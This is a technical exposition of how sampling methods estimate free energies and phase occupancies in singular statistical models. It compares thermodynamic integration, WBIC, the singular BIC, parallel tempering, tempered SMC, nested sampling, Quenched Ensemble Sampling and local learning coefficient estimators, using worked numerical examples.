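The formula for the 5-gon and 6-gon gives ΔF = 6.6 nats at 200 observations. If the chains in both calculations leaked whenever nβ was below 200, the estimates would favour the 6-gon at every larger sample size, even past the predicted crossing at 601 observations. At the crossing, where the true odds are even, the estimated odds would be about 730 to one for the 6-gon.

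Leaks near β = 1 cause a different error. At n = 4,000, an unrestricted chain that starts in the 5-gon can drift into the 5+-gon. The estimate could then be the free energy of the two pentagon phases together, which is about 15 nats lower than the 5-gon's own. Applying the phase labels to the samples at every temperature reveals such leaks.

### Temperature as a smaller sample

Tempering n observations by β has roughly the same effect as using nβ observations. In Watanabe's proof, the leading term of Z(β) depends on n and β only through their product, nβ.

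The match is imperfect because the larger dataset has less random variation in its average loss. In the rescaled integral in Watanabe's proof, the random term is multiplied by √β. In the toy model, the total loss gap between the 6-gon and a particular 5-gon has a standard deviation of 1.6 nats when 4,000 observations are tempered to nβ = 601, compared with 4.2 nats for 601 real observations. The 5-gon phase's advantage from the choice of which feature to neglect would also shrink, from about 4 nats to at most about 1.3. The crossing would then occur at an nβ roughly 150 lower than in real datasets of the smaller size.

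With this reservation, any path from the prior to a posterior above the critical sample size crosses the same phase boundary, near

β = n_cr/n.

For n_cr = 601 and n = 4,000, the crossing is at β ≈ 0.15, where the average total loss over the whole posterior drops by about 72 nats as the 6-gon replaces the 5-gon. The odds of the 5-gon against the 6-gon go from 10:1 to 1:10 as β increases by about 0.06. If a sharp drop of this size fell within a grid interval of width 0.09, it could add up to about 3 nats of error.

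The error is much larger if the chain doesn't cross. Suppose it follows the 5-gon from β = 0.15 to β = 1 and the analyst treats the result as the free energy of the whole posterior. The estimate is too high by the difference between the two phases at β = 1, which is

4,000 × 0.02055 − 1.5 log 4,000 − 2.75 = 67 nats.

If the likelihood includes the factor of one half discussed earlier, the crossing moves to β ≈ 0.33 and the error falls to 26 nats. In either case, the curve of average loss can look smooth, because the chain may sample the 5-gon well at every temperature. Gunawan, Hawkins and colleagues (2018), in *New Estimation Approaches for the Hierarchical Linear Ballistic Accumulator Model*, warn that thermodynamic integration gives incorrect estimates when the samples represent the posterior poorly, and that sampling efficiently at every temperature can be hard. Parallel tempering, in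 which chains at different temperatures exchange states, is one way to attempt this.

The same chain gives a correct result if the analyst labels it as a 5-gon calculation and runs a second one for the 6-gon. The two calculations don't even have to start from the prior. If chains still switch phases often at some inverse temperature b, counting gives ΔF(b) there, and

ΔF(1) = ΔF(b) + ∫_b^1 (E_β[nL_n | B] − E_β[nL_n | A]) dβ.

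For the 5-gon and 6-gon at n = 4,000, the integrand changes only from −72 to −81 between β = 0.15 and 1. Five equal intervals give a trapezoid error of 0.14 nats, and an ESS of 1,000 for each phase at each temperature gives a standard error of about 0.11. This method requires reliable counts at b, but not prior masses or temperatures close to zero. Reliable counts seem feasible here because Chen and colleagues' chains still visited several phases at 1,000 observations.

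### The widely applicable Bayesian information criterion

The free energy is the average height of the curve F′(β) between 0 and 1. By the mean value theorem, the curve reaches this height at some inverse temperature β*, and because the curve always falls, there is only one such point. A single run at β* would therefore be enough:

F = E_{β*}[nL_n].

To find β* approximately, set the free energy formula without its constant, nL_α + λ log n, equal to the integrand nL_α + λ/β*. This gives β* = 1/log n, whatever the value of λ. Watanabe defines the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) as the average total loss at this inverse temperature,

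WBIC = E_β[nL_n] with β = 1/log n,

and proves that β* log n approaches 1 as n grows. At n = 1,000, the run takes place at β = 0.145. Confined to one phase, it estimates nL_α + λ_α log n for that phase.

WBIC can still differ from the free energy by several nats. Watanabe's expansion includes a random term whose standard deviation is below √(λ log n/2) when the model contains the true distribution. For λ = 8.5 and n = 1,000, this bound is 5.4 nats. The term vanishes for regular models and some singular ones. *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2019) states that a difference of order log log n can remain even after averaging over datasets.

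WBIC also loses the constant c_α, because differentiating F(β) removes any term that does not depend on β. In the invented phase at n = 1,000, WBIC estimates the excess at 58.3 nats, close to the true 58.7. Increasing the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 10 raises the true value to 97.9 nats but the WBIC estimate only to 58.7. In the toy model, WBIC confined to each phase would omit the 2.75-nat difference in the prior term and put the crossing near 445 observations instead of 601.

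Friel and colleagues found a similar dependence on the prior in real data. They compared two logistic regressions for diabetes among 532 women. The first used four predictors, and the second added age. The table shows the free energies they obtained with a vague prior. Phases can be compared in the same way as these whole models.

| Method | First model | Second model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
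| Laplace approximation | 257.3 | 259.9 | 2.6 |
| Thermodynamic integration | 260.9 | 264.1 | 3.2 |
| WBIC | 251.5 | 253.5 | 2.0 |
| Average of exp(nL_n) | 279.5 | 285.4 | 5.9 |

The Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution, is a good reference here because a long run that jumped between the models gave almost the same odds, about 14 to one. WBIC is about 6 nats too low for each model, but most of that error cancels in the difference between them. Thermodynamic integration is about 4 nats too high, though its standard error is at most 0.14. Error from the trapezoid rule would have this sign and would not show up in repeated runs at the same temperatures.

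With a unit-information prior, which carries about as much information as one observation, WBIC matched the other reliable methods to two decimal places. The same kind of prior did not help in a regression on 42 pine specimens, where WBIC gave odds of 4.5 to one instead of 10 to one. However, WBIC took about a tenth of the time of thermodynamic integration in the diabetes comparison with the vague prior.

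### The singular BIC

Drton and Plummer use learning coefficients from theory to approximate free energies without sampling. Their method compares nested models, such as mixtures with one, two or three components, so it can compare phases only if each phase corresponds to a separate model in the nested family.

The ordinary Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces λ with half the model's dimension, which is too large when a smaller model already contains the true distribution. For example, in a regression with five responses, three predictors and a coefficient matrix of rank at most 2, half the dimension is 6, but the correct λ is 4.5 if the true rank is 1. At n = 300, BIC then adds 8.6 nats too much to the free energy.

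Using the correct λ seems circular, because it depends on the true model, which the analyst is trying to find. Drton and Plummer solve this by averaging over the possibilities. Let λ_ij be the learning coefficient of model i when the data come from its submodel j, and let

L_ij = (maximum likelihood of model i) × (log n)^(m_ij − 1) / n^(λ_ij),

where m_ij is the multiplicity, which determines the log log n term. They approximate the evidence x_i for model i by an average of the L_ij, weighted by the evidence for each submodel:

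x_i = Σ x_j L_ij / Σ x_j, summed over model i and all its submodels.

The unknown x_i appears on both sides, which makes this a quadratic equation with exactly one positive solution. The analyst solves it for the smallest model first and works upwards. The singular BIC is log x_i. Drton and Plummer prove, under conditions on the models and the true distribution, that the difference between the singular BIC and the log evidence stays bounded in probability as n grows, for every model that contains the true distribution. Like WBIC, the singular BIC doesn't determine the constant.

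They compared the singular BIC with MCMC on exchange rates for six currencies, using models with different numbers of hidden factors. From 143 observations, they drew ten subsamples at each of n = 25, 50, 75 and 100 and computed the posterior probability of each model. The spread of probabilities from the singular BIC matched the MCMC results far better than that from BIC, which was too confident that there were two factors. The singular BIC's log odds for two factors against three were also close to those from MCMC.

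Drton and Plummer acknowledge that the assessment is subjective because the comparison used one particular prior. On the full data, earlier MCMC runs had given the three-factor model a probability of 12% under one prior and 2% under another, a difference of 1.9 nats in the log odds of three factors versus two. The singular BIC cannot reproduce such a difference because it depends on the prior only through the learning coefficients, which are the same for any smooth positive prior.

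## Tempering methods and where they fail

A barrier of height Δ in the loss lowers the log density by nβΔ nats at inverse temperature β, so a chain that never leaves a phase at β = 1 may leave it often at β = 0.1. Tempering methods use hot chains (small β) to find phases, then cool the states they find to β = 1. This works well for some kinds of phases and fails completely for others, including a kind that Bayesian phase transitions can produce.

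### The parallel tempering algorithm

Write U(w) = nL_n(w) for the total loss. Parallel tempering, also called exchange or replica exchange Monte Carlo, runs as follows.

1. Choose inverse temperatures β_0 < β_1 < … < β_K = 1, with β_0 at or near zero, and start one chain at each.
2. Update each chain separately for a few steps, using a sampler that preserves its own tempered posterior.
3. Pick two neighbouring chains, k and k+1, and propose that they exchange their current parameters.
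4. Accept the exchange with probability min(1, exp((β_{k+1} − β_k)(U_{k+1} − U_k))).
5. Record the states and return to step 2.

The colder chain always accepts the hotter chain's state if that state has a lower loss than its own. If the colder chain's loss is 100, the hotter chain's is 110 and their inverse temperatures differ by 0.2, the probability of acceptance is exp(−2), or 14%. The prior and the unknown normalising constants cancel, so the algorithm needs only the two losses.

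The procedure targets the product of the K + 1 tempered posteriors. Let π and π′ be the product density before and after a proposed exchange. Under the acceptance rule, the flow from the first arrangement to the second is proportional to π · min(1, π′/π) = min(π, π′). The reverse flow is the same, so exchanges leave the product distribution unchanged. Its component at β = 1 is the ordinary posterior, so the draws at β = 1 are used to estimate the occupancies.

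*Exchange Monte Carlo Method and Application to Spin Glass Simulations* restricts exchanges to neighbouring temperatures because the acceptance rate falls exponentially as the difference in β grows. A state from a hot chain must therefore move one temperature at a time to reach β = 1.

### Round trips

A round trip takes a state from β = 1 to the hottest chain and back. If the hottest chain samples the prior, it can replace its state with an independent draw at every step, so each round trip brings a new state to β = 1. Machta (2009), in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Parallel Tempering*, notes that several studies tune the temperatures to make this trip as short as possible.

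The average swap rate is a poor substitute for counting round trips. Suppose there are 11 temperatures, and each sweep attempts to swap either the even-numbered or the odd-numbered pairs, chosen at random. If every pair accepts half its attempts, a state performs a random walk and needs 440 sweeps on average for a round trip. If one of the ten pairs instead accepts 0.1% of its attempts, the average swap rate only falls from 50% to 45%, but a round trip takes about 22,400 sweeps on average. In 20,000 sweeps, the 11 states together complete about 500 round trips in the first case and about 10 in the second.

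Good swap rates between every pair of neighboring temperatures don't guarantee that states make round trips between the hottest and coldest. Near a transition, states in phase A can keep swapping among the hotter temperatures while states in phase B swap among the colder ones. A few swaps cross between the two temperature ranges, but they soon reverse.

If no chain ever changes phase by its own moves, the number of states in each phase never changes, and the exchanges only sort them by temperature. Suppose the true odds of B are even at β = 1 and fall tenfold with each step up in temperature. If 3 of the 11 chains start in B, the sorting puts a B state at β = 1 in 99.9% of draws instead of the correct 50%, and an analyst could mistake this for a completed transition.

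### Exchange ratios and temperature spacing

In *Exchange Monte Carlo Method for Bayesian Learning of Singular Learning Machines* (2006), Nagata and Watanabe proposed parallel tempering for neural networks, normal mixtures and other singular models. In *Exchange Monte Carlo Sampling From Bayesian Posterior for Singular Learning Machines* (2008), they argued that parallel tempering helps more in singular models than in regular ones. They supported this by comparing free energies computed from the samples with theoretical values.

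They also studied how often neighbouring chains exchange states, in *Asymptotic behavior of exchange ratio in exchange Monte Carlo method* (2008). The dependence on temperature and on the learning coefficient follows from the earlier result that, within one phase and for β well above 1/n, the excess total loss has a gamma distribution with shape λ and mean λ/β. Averaging the acceptance probability over both chains gives

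exchange ratio = 2 × P(the colder chain has the higher loss).

Changing β only rescales the gamma distribution, so the result depends on λ and on r = β_{k+1}/β_k, but not on the two temperatures separately. For r close to 1, it is approximately

1 − (r − 1) Γ(λ + 1/2) / (√π Γ(λ)),

where Γ is the gamma function. For large λ this is close to 1 − (r − 1)√(λ/π). The table gives values without the approximation in r.

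| Ratio r | λ = 0.5 | λ = 7 | λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 94% | 74% | 36% |
| 1.5 | 87% | 46% | 4% |
| 2 | 78% | 21% | 0.06% |

Equal exchange ratios therefore require a constant r, so the temperatures must be spaced geometrically. In singular models, the prior density of a small excess loss t grows like t^(λ−1). *Algebraic Geometrical Analysis of Metropolis Algorithm* (Nagata and Mototake, 2024) uses this same property to predict acceptance rates for ordinary Metropolis steps. *On Relation between Exchange Ratio and Kullback Divergence in Exchange Monte Carlo* (2006) relates the exchange ratio to the Kullback divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. For the gamma distributions here, the divergence summed over both directions is λ(r − 1)²/r, which also depends only on λ and r.

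A smaller λ allows wider spacing. Atchadé, Roberts and Rosenthal prove in *Towards Optimal Scaling of Metropolis-Coupled Markov Chain Monte Carlo* that, under certain conditions, the best spacing gives an exchange ratio of about 23%. At that ratio, a regular model with 100 parameters (λ = 50) needs 29 intervals to cover the range from β = 0.001 to 1, while a singular model of the same size with λ = 8.5 needs 12. This is one way singular models can benefit more from tempering.

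*Experimental Analysis of Exchange Ratio in Exchange Monte Carlo Method* compares the theoretical exchange ratio with the measured one and proposes the comparison as a convergence check. The check can pass even when all the chains stay in one phase. In the toy model at r = 1.5, theory predicts a ratio of 46% for chains in the pentagon phase (λ = 7) and 41% for chains in the hexagon phase (λ = 8.5). With enough exchanges to distinguish these values, the measured ratio can reveal which of the two phases the chains are sampling, but chains that have converged within only one phase should also show one of these values.

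Geometric spacing also fails where the dominant phase changes. At n = 4,000, the pentagon and hexagon phases balance near β = 0.15, and their average total losses differ by 72 nats. An exchange that would give the colder chain a state 72 nats worse has a 37% chance of acceptance if the inverse temperatures differ by 0.014, but only 0.5% if they differ by 0.075, the gap at r = 1.5. The analyst therefore needs extra temperatures near β = 0.15.

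Methods that choose temperatures automatically can find such places. *Refined Gradient-Based Temperature Optimization for the Replica-Exchange Monte-Carlo Method* (2026) adjusts the temperatures by gradient steps, and describes the geometric progression as a widely used rule. *Sequential Exchange Monte Carlo* (Nabika, Nagata and colleagues, 2025) combines parallel tempering with sequential Monte Carlo (SMC). Tempered SMC starts with a large population of prior draws, called particles, and raises β in steps. At each step it reweights the particles, copies those with high weight, drops those with low weight and moves the remaining particles by MCMC.

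Their sequential exchange method also starts from many samples at the highest temperature and repeatedly chooses the next temperature, but it moves states by exchange instead of copying, and it sets the step sizes as it goes. It was as efficient as parallel tempering and SMC with tuned settings on an artificial distribution with several modes, on fitting peaks in spectra and on a search over discrete variables. Automatic tuning removes much of the work of tempering, but it can't help if no temperature on the path lets the chains find the missing phase.

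### Conditions for fast mixing

Tempering can make equilibration much faster. Machta analyses two wells of equal free energy separated by a barrier that shrinks to zero at a high temperature. If the number of chains grows as the square root of the barrier height, equilibration time grows linearly with the height instead of exponentially. In simulations with barriers from 64 to 512 nats at the coldest temperature, the time grew as the height to the power 0.99. For a barrier of 128 nats, the formula for the best number of chains gives 10 or 11.

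Woodard and colleagues give general conditions that guarantee fast mixing. The analyst divides parameter space into regions, normally one for each mode, and then needs all of the following as the problem grows:

- Every chain mixes fast within each region.
- The hottest chain moves fast between regions.
- Neighbouring temperatures overlap enough for frequent exchanges.
- No region has a much smaller probability on a hot chain than on a colder one.

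Fast here means that the mixing time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. If the modes are symmetric copies of each other, each has the same probability at every temperature, so the last condition holds. Mixtures of equally weighted normal distributions with the same spherical shape are an example. Symmetry is not required, since Woodard and colleagues also prove fast mixing for a normal mixture with unequal weights.

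They measure the last condition by a number γ. For a region whose probability rises steadily with β, γ is the region's probability on the hottest chain divided by its probability at β = 1. The γ for the whole problem is the smallest value over all regions. With two regions, their lower bound on the convergence speed is proportional to γ⁵. If one region has 1% of the mass on the hottest chain and 50% at β = 1, γ is 0.02 and γ⁵ is about 3 in a billion. The bound is far too low to predict running times, but it is useful for separating polynomial from exponential growth in running time, since it no longer guarantees polynomial time if γ shrinks exponentially.

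The balance of flows between A and B shows why this condition matters. At each temperature, Z_A·a = Z_B·b, where a is the chance per step that a chain in A enters B, and b is the chance per step that a chain in B leaves it. Since b is at most one, a can't exceed Z_B/Z_A, the odds of B at that temperature. If B has a billionth of A's mass, a chain in A takes at least a billion steps on average to reach it, however low the barrier. At colder temperatures B may have most of the mass, but a high barrier or a narrow entrance can make a just as small. If every temperature has one of these problems, no chain reaches B, and adding intermediate temperatures doesn't help.

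Machta warns that if the free-energy difference between two phases changes sign at a temperature where the barrier between them is still high, the exchanges push states the wrong way and trap them. An accurate but complex phase tends to produce this sign change when compared with a simpler one, because its lower loss counts for less in the free energy as β falls, while the simpler phase has far more volume.

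### The order of the transition

Physicists call such a transition first-order. Two separate phases coexist at the transition temperature, and typical samples change abruptly as one phase takes over from the other. In a second-order, or continuous, transition, the new phases grow gradually out of the old one. Bhatnagar and Randall proved that tempering is exponentially slow for the three-state Potts model, in which interacting sites each take one of three values, no matter how many temperatures are used or which ones. They conjectured that the model's first-order transition is the cause.

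Ebbers, Knöpfel and colleagues (2012) tested the conjecture on a model that can have either kind of transition, in *Mixing Times for the Swapping Algorithm on the Blume-Emery-Griffiths Model*. The model has N sites with values −1, 0 or 1, and every site interacts equally with every other. A parameter K sets how strongly the interaction favours agreement between sites. As the temperature falls, the model has a continuous transition if K is above about 1.082 and a first-order one if K is somewhat smaller.

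Below the transition temperature, an ordinary Metropolis chain is exponentially slow for both ranges of K. Ebbers and colleagues prove that, at these temperatures, parallel tempering has a spectral gap of at least one over a polynomial in N for the larger values of K. In the first-order range, they prove that simulated tempering, in which a single chain moves between temperatures, has a gap of at most e^(−cN) for some positive constant c, and that parallel tempering is also exponentially slow.

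In a continuous transition, two cold phases branch off from a single hot one. A state stuck in one branch can move up to the temperature where the branches join and come down either branch with equal probability, staying close to typical states throughout. In a first-order transition, the cold phases appear at a distance from the hot phase, so there is no such path.

The order of a transition doesn't always determine whether tempering is slow. Ebbers and colleagues mention an earlier proof that tempering is slow on the Random Energy Model, whose random energies give it only a third-order transition.

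The theorems also concern growth with N, so a finite problem may still be manageable. In *Comparing parallel and simulated tempering enhanced sampling algorithms at phase transition regimes*, Fiore and da Luz (2010) ran parallel tempering at a strong first-order transition in a lattice model of the same type. Long runs gave good results, and parallel tempering moved between phases more often than simulated tempering did. Fiore and da Luz allowed exchanges between non-neighbouring temperatures, citing evidence that such exchanges are essential for crossing high barriers quickly.

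The toy model of superposition may be such a manageable case. At n = 4,000, chains near the crossing at β = 0.15 can probably still change phase by their own moves, as they did at smaller sample sizes, and then pass hexagon configurations to the chain at β = 1. Chen and colleagues did not report trying tempering on this model.

### A spike on a slab

In a spike-and-slab target, a phase can stay out of reach at every temperature. *Fast Bayesian Inference for Exoplanet Discovery in Radial Velocity Data* (Brewer and Donovan, 2015) describes such a target as a broad region of low density, the slab, with a narrow region of high density, the spike, on top of it. The posterior can behave as if it had two peaks even when it has only one, because a chain in the spike rejects moves into the slab, where the density is much lower, and a chain in the slab rarely proposes a move into the spike, which is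 very small.

Yallup (2026), in *Quenched Ensemble Sampling*, uses a version with exact answers. The prior is a standard normal in D dimensions, and the likelihood is

h_1 exp(−‖w‖²/2) + h_2 exp(−‖w‖²/0.02).

The slab term has standard deviation 1 and the spike term 0.1. After multiplication by the prior, the slab's mass is h_1 × 0.707^D and the spike's is h_2 × 0.0995^D. Yallup sets h_2 so that the spike has 90% of the posterior mass at every D. At D = 50, the spike's peak likelihood is then e^100 times the slab's.

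Raising the likelihood to the power β weakens this advantage. As long as the two regions barely overlap, the log odds of the spike are approximately

β log(h_2/h_1) − (D/2) log((1 + 100β)/(1 + β)).

The next table applies this formula. Its second column gives the prior mass of the region where the spike term exceeds the slab term.

| D | Prior mass | Spike at β = 0.5 | Spike at β = 0.9 | Spike at β = 1 | Equal shares at β |
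|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 × 10^(−6) | 0.12% | 57% | 90% | 0.885 |
| 50 | 3 × 10^(−26) | 3 × 10^(−17) | 0.15% | 90% | 0.975 |
| 200 | 2 × 10^(−100) | 3 × 10^(−68) | 10^(−14) | 90% | 0.994 |

In 50 dimensions, the spike has negligible mass until β is close to 1, and by then the chains in the slab can't find the spike's region. Even in 10 dimensions, where the spike has 57% of the mass at β = 0.9, a chain that samples the slab perfectly at that temperature enters the spike's region only about once in 13,000 draws.

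Machta's "golf course" model is a more extreme example of the same problem. Almost all its states have the same high energy, and an exponentially small fraction have a low one. Parallel tempering gives almost no gain, because heating the system doesn't make the low-energy states easier to find.

A lost spike also distorts thermodynamic integration, as a missed crossing did in the toy model. Brewer and Donovan point out that this can happen even if the slab has almost no mass at β = 1, because both regions still matter at some intermediate temperature. They fitted planetary systems to measurements of two stars, ν Oph and Gliese 581, and report such transitions in both datasets.

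### How tempered SMC lost the spike

Yallup ran tempered SMC with 1,000 particles on the spike-and-slab target, choosing the temperature steps so that reweighting kept the ESS at 95%. The table shows the error in the log evidence (log Z, the negative of the free energy) from three repeated runs. It also includes nested sampling and Yallup's Quenched Ensemble Sampling, which descend through levels of loss instead of temperatures.

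| D | Tempered SMC | Quenched Ensemble Sampling | Nested sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2.29 ± 0.00 | −0.01 ± 0.03 | +0.09 ± 0.09 |
| 50 | −2.30 ± 0.00 | +0.16 ± 0.21 | +0.19 ± 0.13 |
| 200 | −2.32 ± 0.01 | +0.04 ± 0.32 | not run |
| 500 | −2.32 ± 0.05 | +0.22 ± 0.12 | not run |

A sampler that measures only the slab finds a tenth of the evidence, so its estimate of the log evidence is off by log 0.1, or −2.30. The errors of tempered SMC are close to this at every dimension. In most rows they also vary much less between runs than the new method's errors, so repeating the run would have made an analyst more confident in the wrong answer.

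Tempered SMC also had a reported effective sample size (ESS) per gradient evaluation five to seven times that of the new method. This ESS measures only how evenly the weights are spread over the particles, so it can be high even when all the particles are in the slab.

A sampler that never enters a phase with a share p of the posterior mass underestimates the log evidence by −log(1 − p). If the spike had only 10% of the mass, the error would be about 0.1 nats, which is easy to overlook, even though the estimated occupancy of the spike would be zero.

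### Nested sampling

Nested sampling does not use a temperature. It draws N points from the prior, then repeatedly removes the point with the highest loss and replaces it with a new prior draw whose loss must be lower than that of the removed point, so the points move to progressively lower loss.

Let X be the prior mass of the parameters below the current level. Each replacement shrinks X by a factor of about 1 − 1/N, so after i replacements X is about e^(−i/N). Each removed point represents a thin shell of prior mass, and summing likelihood times shell mass over the removed points gives the evidence.

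Each step depends only on how the losses rank, so a first-order transition doesn't stop the descent. In the 50-dimensional example, loss depends only on distance from the origin, so the region below any level is a ball. Typical slab points lie at log X = −7 and typical spike points at log X = −93. With N = 1,000, each replacement shrinks the ball by only 0.1%, so the method reaches the spike after about 93,000 replacements. On the way, it passes through intermediate distances where the tempered posterior has almost no mass at any β.

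The output can also reveal a transition. Brewer and Donovan recommend plotting log L against log X, where L is the likelihood, and looking for a convex stretch. At inverse temperature β, the weight of a likelihood level depends on β log L + log X. If the curve is concave everywhere, this sum has a single maximum at every β. A convex stretch allows two maxima at some β, which correspond to two coexisting phases.

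Nested sampling has serious drawbacks, however. Inside the allowed region, its target is just the prior, so the chain gets no gradient information about where the loss is lower until it hits the boundary. Yallup writes that as a general-purpose method it has seen limited use beyond about 100 dimensions. On a simple normal target in D dimensions, the number of likelihood evaluations for nested sampling grew as D^1.75, while the number of gradient evaluations for tempered SMC grew as D^0.86. A tenfold increase in dimension therefore multiplies these counts by about 56 and 7, respectively. At D = 100, nested sampling was also off by 0.66 nats, which Yallup attributes mainly to poor mixing of the chains that generate the replacement points.

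The usual stopping rule can end the run too early. Under this rule, the run stops when the remaining prior mass X times the highest likelihood found so far falls below e^(−3), or 5%, of the evidence already counted. In the 50-dimensional example with 1,000 points, this would happen near log X = −15. The spike's region begins at about log X = −59, so the run would end before finding the spike and underestimate the log evidence by the same 2.3 nats as tempering.

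For the results in the table, Yallup lowered the threshold from e^(−3) to e^(−2.5D−20), which is e^(−145) at D = 50. An analyst who doesn't know how narrow the hidden phase might be has no sure way to choose the threshold. Lowering it makes the run longer, and a run stopped at any threshold can miss a phase that lies below it.

### Quenched Ensemble Sampling

Yallup's method keeps the descent through loss levels but softens the boundary so that gradients become useful. At level u, the target density is proportional to

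φ(w) (u − U(w))^ν for U(w) < u, and zero elsewhere.

With ν = 0, this is the target of nested sampling. With positive ν, the density falls smoothly to zero at the boundary. The loss contributes −ν∇U/(u − U) to the gradient of the log density, as it would in a tempered posterior with inverse temperature ν/(u − U). The effective temperature at each particle therefore depends on how far its loss is below u. If u is set to ν/β and ν goes to infinity, the target becomes an ordinary tempered posterior.

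At each stage, the algorithm lowers the level until reweighting would reduce the ESS to a chosen fraction, 95% in the analytic tests. The average change in the particles' weights estimates how much the softened volume has shrunk. The algorithm then replaces particles left above the new level with copies of survivors and moves every particle with Langevin steps that include an accept-reject test. Multiplying the volumes by e^(−u) and integrating over levels gives the evidence up to a known constant. The same weights turn the stored particles into posterior samples.

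Yallup uses ν = 2 by default. On the spike-and-slab target in 200 dimensions, every value tried between 0.75 and 2.25 gave an evidence estimate consistent with the exact value. At ν = 4 the error in log evidence was −2.24 nats, nearly as large as the error from tempering. At ν = 0.5 it was −0.78 nats, and the run needed 3.6 times as many gradients as at ν = 4. The range that worked isn't wide, and Yallup chose the default partly by testing on this target.

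The method needs more computation than tempering where there is no transition. On the normal target, its computation grew as D^1.21, and at D = 10,000 its error was −0.89 ± 0.71 nats, against −0.12 ± 0.18 for tempered SMC. In comparisons of activation functions for small neural networks, the two methods agreed to within 0.6 nats, and Yallup found no sign of separate phases in the networks' posteriors.

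Tempering can fail even with many temperatures, as a test on a physical model shows. The model is a field on a 40 × 40 lattice (1,600 dimensions) at a first-order transition, where the ordered and disordered phases should have equal probability. A barrier of about 741 nats separates them. Tempered SMC with 8,000 particles never entered the ordered phase, whether it used 20 temperatures or 10,000. Quenched Ensemble Sampling, using about 11,500 levels, put 54.3% of the mass in the ordered phase, with a spread of 0.9% between runs.

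The comparison with 50% is only partly independent, because Yallup located the transition point with preliminary runs of the new method. Still, the new method clearly reached both phases, and tempering did not.

### Which phases each method can reach

Yallup's last analytic target has two modes of equal mass, at μ and −μ. Chains can't cross between them in the steps allowed, so a population method must keep particles in both modes as it descends. The correct occupancy of each mode is 0.5, and the table gives the mean and spread over three runs.

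| D | Tempered SMC | Quenched Ensemble Sampling | Nested sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 ± 0.02 | 0.49 ± 0.24 | 0.51 ± 0.22 |
| 50 | 0.49 ± 0.04 | 0.60 ± 0.19 | 0.61 ± 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.45 ± 0.05 | 0.46 ± 0.13 | not run |
| 200 | 0.52 ± 0.20 | 0.63 ± 0.25 | not run |

Tempering does at least as well here, and up to 100 dimensions its estimates vary much less from run to run. A spread of 0.24 around an occupancy of one half corresponds to an error of about 1 nat in the free-energy difference.

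Some of the extra spread in nested sampling comes from chance. Each time the sampler deletes one point and copies another, the number of points in each of two equal, separated modes may change by one. After the volume has shrunk by H nats, the standard deviation of each mode's share of the N points is about √(H/(2N)), or 0.11 for H = 25 and N = 1,000. Quadrupling N halves it. An analyst who wants occupancies as well as the total evidence should therefore compare several runs.

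The two targets differ in how their phases' relative volumes change with temperature. Tempering suits phases that keep a reasonable share of the mass at high temperature and are separated only by a barrier at β = 1. Symmetric copies of a solution are the clearest case, and phases with similar learning coefficients and prior mass may also qualify. Methods that descend through loss levels suit a narrow phase whose share of the mass is negligible on the hotter chains.

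These methods have their own limit, which the spike-and-slab target doesn't test because its spike sits at the centre of the slab. Suppose the narrow phase is off-centre and surrounded by a ridge of high loss. Once the level drops below the top of the ridge, the allowed region splits in two, and only points already inside the ridge can lead to the narrow phase. If the region inside the ridge holds a millionth of the allowed prior mass when the split occurs, a population of 1,000 points will miss it 99.9% of the time. No choice of levels or temperatures fixes this, but an analyst who already knows of the phase, for example from a trained network, can start a separate calculation inside it.

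## Tracking learning-coefficient estimates as the sample size grows

A chain that stays inside one known phase gives an estimate of that phase's learning coefficient λ from a single temperature, which takes far less computation than finding a free energy along a whole path. Given the losses and learning coefficients of two phases, the free energy formula then predicts roughly where their occupancies cross. Estimates of λ are easy to misread, because samples can leave the phase without obviously affecting the result, and an estimate can rise with the sample size while the posterior stays in one phase.

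### The local estimator

To estimate the local learning coefficient at a parameter w*, Lau and colleagues draw samples from the density proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

The quadratic penalty replaces the prior and pulls samples towards w*, with a strength set by γ. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ(E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)).

This estimator takes a local version of WBIC, subtracts the reference loss at w*, and multiplies the result by β. As in thermodynamic integration, the total loss near a minimum exceeds its lowest value by about λ/β on average, so multiplying the excess by β gives about λ. The standard error is about √(λ/ESS), or 0.29 for λ = 8.5 and an ESS of 100.

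Lau and colleagues define w* as a minimum of the average loss over all possible data, but in practice they use a minimum found by training. In a regular model that contains the true distribution, the true parameter's total loss on the dataset is on average about d/2 nats above the lowest achievable. Using the true parameter as w* instead of the trained minimum would therefore lower the estimate by about βd/2 on average. The expected estimate is d/2, so this would reduce it to about zero at β = 1 and by 14% at β = 1/log n with n = 1,000. Lau and colleagues worried about using the same data to find w* and to estimate λ, but saw no harm in their tests.

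The estimator multiplies any error in the reference loss by nβ. With β = 1/log n, an error of 0.001 changes λ̂ by 0.14 at n = 1,000 and by 72 at n = 1,000,000. Hitchcock and Hoogland take the reference loss from a single minibatch, which is safe only if the loss at w* varies very little between minibatches.

Multiplying the variance of the total loss by β² gives another estimate of λ, which does not depend on the reference. However, noise in the loss evaluations increases this variance. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) studies this problem on the losses u² and u²v², adding an unknown constant and random noise to every evaluation. At its setting of nβ = 10,000, noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 adds 1 to an estimate that should be 0.5.

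The loss u²v² also shows how slowly an estimate can converge. Its λ is 1/2, but the volume of near-optimal parameters has an extra logarithmic factor. Exact sampling over a square of half-width 2 therefore gives an estimate of only about 0.43 at nβ = 10,000.

### Temperature, penalty, step size and burn-in

The usual inverse temperature is β = 1/log n. According to Watanabe's theory, as Hitchcock and Hoogland restate it, the estimator is unbiased for large n if β is a constant divided by log n and the samples come from a suitable bounded neighbourhood. The Gaussian penalty has no hard boundary, so this result does not cover it. A smaller β lowers barriers, so the chain can leave its phase more easily.

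The penalty strength γ determines which directions count. In a direction where the loss has curvature h, the contribution to λ̂ is

½ × nβh / (nβh + γ).

A direction with curvature h contributes close to 1/2 to the estimate if nβh is much larger than γ, and close to zero if it is much smaller. Suppose a phase has 20 directions with curvature 0.01, and γ is 10. With β = 1/log n, these directions contribute 1.3 at n = 1,000 and 9.0 at n = 100,000, so the estimate rises by 7.7 without any change of phase. Repeating the calculation with another γ helps to identify this effect, because the rise then occurs at different sample sizes.

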